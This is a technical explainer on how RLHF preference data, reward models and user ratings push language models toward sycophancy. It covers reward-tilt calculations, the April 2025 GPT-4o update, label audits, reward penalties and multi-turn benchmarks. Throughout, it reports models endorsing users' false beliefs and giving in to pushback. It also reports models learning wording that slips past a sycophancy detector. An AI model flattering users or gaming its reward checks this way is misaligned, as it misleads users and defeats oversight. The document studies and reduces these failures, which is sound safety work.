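In the procedure that Bai and colleagues describe for HH-RLHF, the workers who chose between replies had written the requests themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe these workers as choosing replies "as if they had written the requests", which suggests instead that they were standing in for the users.

In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the people who wrote the messages also chose between the replies, so the table's gap between the two datasets on invalid moral claims can't come from a difference between authors' and outsiders' choices. A difference in sincerity might explain part of it. Anthropic's workers wrote messages as a paid task and may not have believed all of them, while visitors to Chatbot Arena brought their own questions. Anthropic also told its workers that "lying isn't helpful". The topics and models differed too, so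 we can't tell from the data which of these differences mattered.

Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues break the preference for agreement down by turn number. Bai and colleagues plot their reward model's accuracy by turn, but that accuracy could stay constant even if labelers' preference for agreement grew or shrank.

This omission is serious for multi-turn data. From turn 2 onward, the user can dispute an earlier reply, and by then may have put some effort into defending a position. The margin on these pushback turns could be much larger than the overall figure. A researcher could check this using the unrolled rows of any of these datasets.

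### Mixed pairs set the reward

A small margin in favor of agreement can still make the model sycophantic, because most pairs don't affect whether it gives in to a user who is wrong. If both replies at turn 3 keep 1989, or both change it to 1991, the labeler chooses between them on tone or detail. Shapira and colleagues show that only *mixed pairs*, in which one reply endorses the false belief and the other corrects it, can make the reward favor endorsing or correcting it.

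The Meta study contains figures close to this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues flagged every reply that agreed when it should have corrected or qualified. In HH-RLHF, 8.8% of pairs had a flagged chosen reply and an unflagged rejected one, and 6.4% had the reverse. The difference is only about 2 points because the flags matched in the other 85% of pairs. Where the flags differed, workers chose the reply with the inappropriate agreement 58% of the time. The same calculation gives 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment.

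A reward model turns such percentages into scores. The *reward tilt* is the average reward of replies that endorse a user's false belief minus that of replies that correct it. If $P$ is the share of labelers who would choose the agreeing reply $y_1$ over the correcting reply $y_0$, and the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, the tilt for history $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

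averaged over mixed pairs. Suppose labelers choose the apology in 60% of mixed pairs at turn 3, and suppose, to keep things simple, that all apologies have the same reward and so do all replies that keep 1989. The tilt is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$.

The number of mixed pairs doesn't appear in the formula. With enough data, a dataset with 5% mixed pairs produces the same tilt as one with only mixed pairs. In theory, adding thousands of good pairs about other subjects would not reduce the tilt.

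### Training magnifies the tilt

The policy in the worked example starts out apologizing 30% of the time when a user disputes a correct date. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the rate of agreement changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $A$ is 1 for a reply that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the KL weight used here.) The covariance is positive when $e^{r/\beta}$ is larger, on average, among agreeing replies. In that case training makes the model more sycophantic, and otherwise it doesn't.

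Only the difference in reward matters, so in the example we can give the replies that keep 1989 a reward of 0 and the apologies a reward of 0.405. With $\beta = 1$, $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 for the correct replies and 1.5 for the apologies. The covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (1.5 - 1) = 0.105$, and $Z(x)$ is the average, $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 1.15$. Dividing the covariance by $Z(x)$ gives an increase of about 9 percentage points, so the trained model apologizes about 39% of the time.

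With $\beta = 0.2$ the labels are the same, but $e^{r/\beta}$ for an apology is now $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$. The odds of an apology rise from 3:7 to more than 3:1, so the model apologizes about 76% of the time, more often than the labelers chose the apology. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of preference, always starting from 30%.

| Mixed pairs in which labelers choose agreement | Model agrees, β = 1 | Model agrees, β = 0.2 | Model agrees, β = 0.1 |
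|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 52% | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

In the first row, if labelers usually choose the correction, the same mechanism makes the model less sycophantic, and more optimization helps. The most important factor is whether labelers choose the correction more than half the time.

The effect also depends on how often the model apologized before training, because the factor $0.3 \times 0.7$ in the covariance shrinks toward zero as that rate approaches 0 or 1. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a 60% preference, a model that started at 1% would end up at 7%. Good supervised fine-tuning therefore gives some protection, since the reward can only promote replies that the model already produces.

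In a conversation, the user can also push back more than once. If the model gives in to 39% of first challenges, and a second challenge works as often as the first, a user who pushes back twice will get a concession in 63% of conversations.

### Where the calculation can mislead

Real replies within each group differ in reward, so the sign of the average tilt can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign is reliable only when optimization is weak. They also construct cases in which labelers usually prefer agreement but the average tilt is negative.

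Suppose four in five apologies are plausible and beat the correct reply 65% of the time, while one in five is absurdly servile and wins only 2% of the time. Labelers choose the apology in 52% of mixed pairs, but the servile apologies lose so heavily that the average log odds, the tilt, is −0.28. A team that checked only the average reward would therefore expect optimization to reduce apologies. With very weak optimization ($\beta = 10$), the rate of apologies does fall slightly, from 30% to 29.7%. With stronger optimization ($\beta = 1$), it rises to 39%, because the policy drops the servile apologies and produces more of the plausible ones.

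The theory also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The reward model has unlimited data and can give any reply any score.
- The policy reaches the exact optimum of the training objective, which real algorithms only approximate.
- In the simplest version, the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices perfectly.

The last assumption need not hold exactly. If all the real and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs are between 10% and 90%, a tilt of 0.405 in people's choices still gives a positive tilt in the reward, provided the model's average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

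The theory's assumption of unlimited data is the one most likely to hide a problem. With unlimited data, the reward model learns each history separately, so pairs where the user was right have no effect on histories where the user is wrong. An actual reward model generalizes from one to the other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when labelers have good reasons to reward agreement with valid claims, they may teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. HH-RLHF seems exposed to this because it has large margins on valid claims. The worked example leaves out this generalization, so the true effect could be larger than it suggests.

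### The tilt in existing reward models

To find out how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took trivia and other factual questions and added a false belief held by the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user pushed back on the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", much like turn 3 of the Berlin Wall conversation. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models.

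The tilt was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward favored the correction on most of them. It was positive slightly more often after "Are you sure?" than after a suggested answer, and the rate was similar across question sets and types of reward model. The researchers had instructed a model to write each kind of reply, so the replies may be more extreme than those a policy would produce without such instructions.

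An average over all prompts could miss this pattern. Suppose the tilt is +0.4 on 35% of prompts and −0.4 on the rest, and the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time on every prompt. With $\beta = 0.2$, training would raise agreement to 76% on the first group and lower it to 5% on the second, but the overall rate would still be 30%.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts behavior, using best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ replies and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, the share of sycophantic replies rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt. The prediction held even though they had measured the tilt on replies from a different model. A model fully trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before RLHF.

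Best-of-$N$ can turn a small difference in scores into a large change in behavior, because it uses only the order of the scores. If apologies always scored even slightly above correct replies, a model that apologized 30% of the time would do so 76% of the time with $N = 4$, because it would give a correct reply only when all four samples were correct, which has a probability of $0.7^4$, or 24%. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, which weakens the effect.

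These tests support the link from reward to behavior, but they don't test the link from labels to reward, since the researchers didn't examine the labels used to train the public reward models.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to showing the whole chain from labels to model behavior. They tested the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the HH-RLHF data. Using prompts about 266 common misconceptions, they compared convincing sycophantic replies with corrections that either explained the mistake or didn't. The reward model preferred the sycophantic reply to an unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred an explained correction to the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

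People showed a similar weakness. Five crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, judged each pair of a sycophantic reply and an explained correction. They were independent of the user who stated the misconception, though some may have believed it too. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A model trained on pairs of persuasive errors and curt corrections is thus likely to learn to favor the errors, whoever labels the pairs.

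Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies made the chosen reply less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested, or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it. The model was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be the only source of sycophancy.

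The clearest evidence that the effect grows during training comes from a study that used an AI judge instead of human labelers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from a language model that graded replies against a rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they compared a rubric that rewarded the value with one that rewarded its opposite. The rubric for social harmony, which another model had written, instructed the judge to favor replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

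| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement from rewarding the value (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The increase was steady but modest, from 36.9% under the opposite rubrics to 39.9%, and by the end all 20 values showed an increase. The researchers had picked values likely to reward agreement, whereas 20 values picked at random moved the model in both directions.

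### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback apparently making a product more sycophantic is the GPT-4o update that reached ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

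Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The reward tilt shows how that can happen, because when a team combines two rewards, their tilts combine in the same proportions. As an invented example (OpenAI has not published its weights), suppose the main reward has a tilt of −0.3, which favors correction, and the thumbs ratings have a tilt of +0.5. If the ratings get 20% of the weight, the combined tilt is −0.14 and training still reduces sycophancy. At 40%, the tilt is +0.02 and training starts to increase it. Ratings that are useful for most other purposes can therefore increase sycophancy without dominating the reward, as long as they more than cancel the main reward's tilt toward correction.

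OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update based on the positive results. The user trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users' ratings favor agreement, a trial that counts those ratings will favor it too, so this trial was a poor way to catch sycophancy.

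The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a quick fix, and it later withdrew the update.

Like the labels in a multi-turn dataset, thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the messages, in the middle of a real conversation. But a user rates one reply without seeing an alternative, so the ratings don't provide preference pairs with a shared history. Users also decide when to rate, and someone who has just won an argument with the model may be more likely to do so than someone who got a routine answer.

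OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Any label given at turn 3 has the same limitation. A user who insists on 1991 may like the apology at first but like it much less after handing in the essay.

The incident makes it plausible that ratings given inside a conversation push a model toward agreement, and it shows that a company with several other safeguards can miss the result. It doesn't show how large the effect of the ratings was. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes figures on sycophancy, results from a version trained without the ratings, or a comparison of ratings from early and late turns.

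## Detecting and reducing sycophancy in the data and the model

A team that collects multi-turn preferences can start looking for sycophancy before training, by checking its labels for cases where people rewarded the model for giving in.

### Auditing the pushback turns

The audit has four steps:

1. **Find the pushback turns.** A search for phrases like "are you sure" finds the obvious ones, and a language model can find others, such as "My teacher told us 1991." Someone should read a random sample of the remaining turns to see what both methods missed.
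2. **Mark whether the user was right.** The options are right, wrong, and contested or a matter of opinion. Whoever does this should check a source and shouldn't see the candidate replies or the label.
3. **Note whether the user gave a new reason.** Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, a test of sycophancy in conversations, separate giving in to pressure from changing an answer in response to evidence. "I remember 1991" is pressure, while a dated newspaper page is evidence.
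4. **Compute the agreement margin** separately for right and wrong users, for early and late turns, and for prompt authors and independent labelers.

Language models can do some of this work. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to flag inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human judges on 275 of 299 examples and experts on 93% of another 99. A team should still check any automated margins against a few hundred human judgments of its own.

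Here is an invented result for 1,000 pushback pairs that both the prompt author and an independent labeler judged:

| User | Turn | Pairs | Margin, authors | Margin, independent labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2–3 | 240 | +38% | +41% |
| Right | 4 or later | 160 | +35% | +40% |
| Wrong | 2–3 | 360 | +4% | −22% |
| Wrong | 4 or later | 240 | +18% | −20% |

When the user is right, everyone rightly favors the reply that concedes. When the user is wrong, independent labelers favor the correction but authors don't, especially late in the conversation. If the two replies are equally agreeable in 40% of pairs, a margin of +18% means that authors chose the more agreeable reply in 65% of the remaining pairs. In the worked example, a weaker preference of 60% made the model apologize 76% of the time. The standard error in the bottom row would be about 5 points, or more if a few conversations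 supplied many of the pairs.

With these results, the team should train on the independent labels wherever the user is wrong and keep the authors' labels elsewhere. If the independent labelers had also favored agreement with wrong users, switching labelers wouldn't have helped, and they would have needed better evidence. A negative margin when the user is right would mean the dataset has the opposite fault and teaches the model to deny its mistakes.

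Results can also differ by how much depends on the user's claim. In Chatbot Arena, the overall margin that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured rose from 7.8% when little depended on the claim to 16.3% when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. A team therefore can't assume that labelers become more careful when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### The labeler's condition

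In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose auditing for the labeler's condition at the time of labeling, which none of these splits would reveal. They suggest that people under sustained stress may come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and postpone advice. This preference differs from sycophancy because a comforting reply need not endorse a false belief.

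Checks on agreement between labelers could miss the problem. If a whole team works the same long shifts on the same distressing material, its members' judgments may shift together, so they continue to agree. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the bias either, because the reward model learns the average preference across all working conditions. Suppose labelers choose the comforting reply 48% of the time when rested and 70% when strained. If a quarter of the labels come from strained sessions, the average is 53.5%, so training would favor the comforting reply instead of discouraging it.

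Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't tried the framework on real labels. They offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, which would compare how three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, reply to the same 200 prompts. The pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but it couldn't show that labelers' stress caused a difference. Their most direct prediction is that the preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires records that only the companies have. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from the work of comparing replies.

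A team collecting its own data can test this with little extra work. It can record when each session began and what the labeler worked on before it, then compare the same person's choices early and late in a shift.

### Relabeling and reweighting

Labelers who recheck a disputed pair should see the evidence, such as an encyclopedia entry with the date for turn 3 of the Berlin Wall conversation. The team should recheck all the disputed pairs, or a random sample, rather than only those in which the author chose agreement. Otherwise the new labels can only move choices toward correction, and pairs in which the author wrongly chose correction stay mislabeled.

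Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend reweighting, so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. Relabeling should come first. In the invented dataset, giving more weight to pairs with wrong users before relabeling would strengthen the bias in the original labels. After relabeling, the team could weight the 600 pairs with wrong users by 5/6 each and the 400 pairs with right users by 5/4 each, so that both groups count equally.

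Neither repair helps at turns where both candidate replies give in, or where both hold firm. Those turns need new replies.

### Why the data need both kinds of user

New pushback pairs should include cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose the correct year is 1989. If the model has said 1989 and the user writes "I remember 1991. Are you sure?", the chosen reply keeps 1989. If the model has said 1991 and the user writes "I remember 1989. Are you sure?", the chosen reply concedes. The user should sound equally confident in both cases, and the replies should be similar in length and tone. Otherwise the model can learn to respond to the wording instead of the facts.

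To see why one kind alone is harmful, take a reward with only two parts:

$$r = a\,c + b\,k$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the reply concedes, $k$ is 1 if it gives the correct answer, and each is 0 otherwise. The chosen reply scores higher than the rejected one by $b - a$ when the user is wrong and by $b + a$ when the user is right.

If every user in the data is wrong, training can increase $b - a$ either by raising $b$ or by lowering $a$. Lowering $a$ is often easier, because a concession is usually obvious from a reply's first sentence, while checking the answer takes knowledge. Suppose training ends with $a = -2$ and $b = 1$. The correct reply then scores 3 points higher than the incorrect one when the user is wrong, but 1 point lower when the user is right, so the model sticks to its mistakes when users correct them. If every user in the data is right, training could end with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$,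 and the model would agree with users even when they are wrong. With equal numbers of both, any nonzero $a$ hurts one kind of pair more than it helps the other, so the reward has to depend on which answer is correct.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested this with real models. Two small language models debated trivia questions for up to four turns, and the software generated several alternative replies at each turn. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all later replies that followed from it. The researchers paired replies to the same history that had different answers and different scores. Pairs that taught resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some of them for the balanced dataset. They trained with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies and then with DPO.

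The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three training runs. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training pairs | Other speaker argues for a wrong answer | Other speaker argues for the right answer | Average of the two | Before "Are you sure?" | After "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 | 73.1 | 40.1 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
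| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 73.4 |

After training on resistance alone, the model accepted a valid correction only 13.7% of the time. It also became slightly worse at defending right answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. The same training made the two smaller models much better at defending right answers. Training on both kinds of pair gave the best result in every column.

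In a separate test, an opponent argued for false claims over several rounds. The original 70B model adopted the claim 61% of the time, compared with 23% after balanced training and 15% after resistance training. A team that ran only this test would have picked the resistance-trained model, which almost never accepts corrections.

The balanced training seems to have taught the models to compare answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the 8B model's decisions to switch or stay from a handful of measurements. Only the probabilities the model gave to its old answer and to the proposed one mattered, and how confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing answers works for trivia, where a model can often recognize the right answer even if it didn't produce it. It would help less with a fact the model doesn't know, or with a moral question that has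 no answer key. The other speaker was also always a model rather than a person with a stake in the argument.

Carefully built preference pairs may still make a model sycophantic if the model that wrote the replies is sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy can pass from one model to another through preference pairs that have nothing to do with agreement. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect examples had only a weak effect on sycophancy, though the same filter worked well against other behaviors. Replacing DPO with any of six related methods left sycophancy as high or higher. Even if an audit finds no problems in the labels, the team therefore still has to test the trained model for sycophancy.

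### Scoring agreement and correction

If the team trains a reward model, it can test that model next. For each held-out conversation in which the user pushes back, the team needs several replies that agree with the user and several that correct the user, all similar in length and tone. The reward model should score the correcting replies higher when the user is wrong and the agreeing replies higher when the user is right.

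Average scores can mislead because optimization favors the highest-scoring replies in each group. A better test averages $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is a reply's score and $\beta$ is the KL weight planned for training. Let $m_1$ be this average over the agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over the correcting replies. If $m_1 > m_0$ when the user is wrong, the theory predicts that training will make the model more sycophantic. The sampled replies should be typical of the policy's output, since the averages are meant to describe it.

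Relabeling is the natural response to a bad result, but Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward itself. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF solution that agrees with false claims no more often than the model did before training. The answer is to subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every reply that endorses the user's false belief. With $p$ as the rate of agreement before training, the odds of agreement afterward are

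$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}\cdot e^{-\lambda/\beta}$$

and they return to their starting value when the last two factors cancel:

$$\lambda = \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is already smaller than $m_0$, no penalty is necessary. (Shapira and colleagues write $1/\beta$ where this formula has $\beta$.)

In the worked example, apologies had a reward of 0.405, correct replies had 0, and the model apologized 30% of the time before training. The formula gives a penalty of 0.405 for any $\beta$, which makes the two rewards equal and returns the apology rate to 30%. At $\beta = 0.2$, the model would apologize 76% of the time with no penalty and 54% with a penalty of 0.2. A penalty of 0.8 would reduce the rate to about 6%, but would change the policy more than the constraint requires.

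When replies within a group differ, the right penalty depends on $\beta$. In the earlier case, four in five apologies were plausible and the rest were absurdly servile. The formula gives a penalty of 0.40 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.57 at $\beta = 0.2$, although the average reward favored the correct reply, which would suggest no penalty was needed.

The penalty works only when the software detects both a false belief and a reply that endorses it, which is hard because people often imply their beliefs and a reply can endorse one through what it leaves out. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.2$, suppose the detector misses one apology in five because the wording is subtle. Those apologies keep their reward of 0.405, and the model agrees 50% of the time despite the penalty. Subtle apologies grow from 20% of all apologies to 65%, so training has mostly taught the model to give in using wording that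 the detector misses.

If the detector wrongly judged a correct user to be wrong, the penalty would discourage valid concessions. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who had earlier reduced sycophancy in best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting a similar signal from the reward.

### A reward with a separate weight for sycophancy

An ordinary reward model gives one score and doesn't show how much of it comes from agreement. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built one that does. They turned the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores a reply on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

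$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights to rankings that each model made with the constitution as a guide.

To score sycophancy, the grader compares a reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance has changed. The same method would suit a turn where the user pushes back. A team could compare the reply to "I remember 1991. Are you sure?" with the reply to a neutral request to check the date.

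For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. An ordinary reward model would have hidden this fault, but here the weight could be read and changed. Larger penalties made the trained models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user liked it. This held for all three models, and it held for arguments even though the models were trained only on poems and math solutions.

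Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with *sign constraints*, under which weights on desirable behaviors can't be negative and weights on undesirable ones can't be positive. The data still determine the size of each weight, but biased labels can't give the sycophancy criterion a positive one. The results were similar to those of the unconstrained version. The constraints allow a weight of zero, though, so they don't guarantee a penalty for sycophancy. Labelers' preference for agreement could also affect the reward through a related criterion, such as supportiveness.

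The evidence so far covers single replies to a request for feedback. The researchers chose the highest-scoring reply from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it, so they didn't test whether the reward still works when a policy can search for replies that fool the grader. Even without such a search, and with a large penalty, the user's opinion still had some effect because of grading errors.

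### Testing the trained model over several turns

The simplest test of the trained model is the "Are you sure?" test. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ask a trivia question, reply to the answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", and ask for a final answer. They report accuracy before and after the challenge. The original Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%.

The drop in accuracy alone isn't a good measure. After resistance training, the model lost only 0.4 points, but it was right just 44% of the time to begin with. A model that never changes its answer would have no drop. A fuller report gives the share of right answers that became wrong and the share of wrong answers that became right, and adds a second set of questions in which the user supplies the correct answer.

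SYCON Bench, introduced in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025), covers longer arguments with 500 conversations of five turns each. In 100 debates, the model must defend an assigned position while the user repeats the same disagreement. In another 200 conversations the user relies on a stereotype, and in the remaining 200 on a false assumption. In these conversations, the user's later messages follow a plan, such as citing personal experience and then a study.

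The benchmark has two measures. *Turn of Flip* is how long the model holds out before it first gives in. The published scores appear to run from 0, if the first reply already fails, to 5, if the model never gives in. *Number of Flips* counts how often the model changes sides. These are the scores for four of the 17 models tested:

| Model | Debate, Turn of Flip | Debate, Number of Flips | Stereotypes, Turn of Flip | False assumptions, Turn of Flip |
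|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.92 |

These models date from early 2025 or before. They rarely changed their position when a user simply disagreed in a debate, but did much worse when the user's mistake was implicit. Hong and colleagues conclude that training models to follow human preferences makes them more sycophantic, but their own figures are mixed. On stereotypes, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B kept its position for an average of 0.85 turns, compared with 1.53 for the version without that training. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was higher with instruction training, at 2.36 turns compared with 1.17.

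Like the "Are you sure?" test, SYCON Bench can reward stubbornness. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its scoring to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence. The scoring counted a flip in 25, but their own judge found no sycophancy in 14 of those. The judge also found sycophancy in 9 conversations without a flip, where the model had agreed with the user from the start. The scoring wasn't designed for such conversations, so these results are a warning about how to use the benchmark rather than a measure of its error rate.

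FIGS has scores for much newer models. A simulated user sends five messages, adapting to each reply, and an AI judge rates the whole conversation. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy and 110 test whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings and respects their choices. Without special instructions, models failed from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. In 94% of the failures, the part the judge objected to came after the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed them.

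None of the eight models refused to change its position when the user brought good evidence. Their main problem was giving in, but that may not be true of a model trained on pushback pairs.

An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy to 7.4% for Gemini and 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra, but it also made the models colder. On the other 110 scenarios, Gemini's failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A longer instruction to be both accurate and proportionately warm reduced sycophancy to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that instruction against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result is a good reason to write warmth into the chosen replies of pushback pairs. For example, a chosen reply can keep the right date and add that 1989 and 1991 are easy to mix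 up.

These percentages don't estimate how often models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This makes the conversations harder than usual, especially for that model. They also advise against using their judge as a training reward, since a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

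For longer pressure, *SPINE* (2026) runs conversations of up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply.

### Separating training from user profiles

Many assistants place a profile of the user in the context, which can itself make replies more sycophantic. A sycophantic reply from a finished product therefore isn't necessarily a fault of the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions with and without a one-paragraph profile that matched the user asking. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

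A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. About 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation about unrelated science and math questions reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, while the same amount of conversation with personal content raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that content came from someone else. When the science and math questions came between the profile and the user's message, the total increase was only 2.42 points. The profiles were synthetic and detailed, so the effect in a real product could be smaller.

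To find out where a problem comes from, a team can test the model before and after preference training, each time with and without a profile. The histories and system instructions have to stay the same, since the FIGS results show how much a single instruction can change. Here is an invented result for the rate of inappropriate agreement:

| Model | No profile | Matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 20% | 25% |
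| After preference training | 28% | 40% |

Without a profile, preference training added 8 points, so the team should go back to its labels. Training also made the model more sensitive to who is asking, as the effect of the profile grew from 5 points to 12. If the two rows had been identical, preference training would not have been the cause, and the team should not start by relabeling the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing how the product uses profiles, for example by summarizing them differently or leaving them out when the user needs a factual correction.
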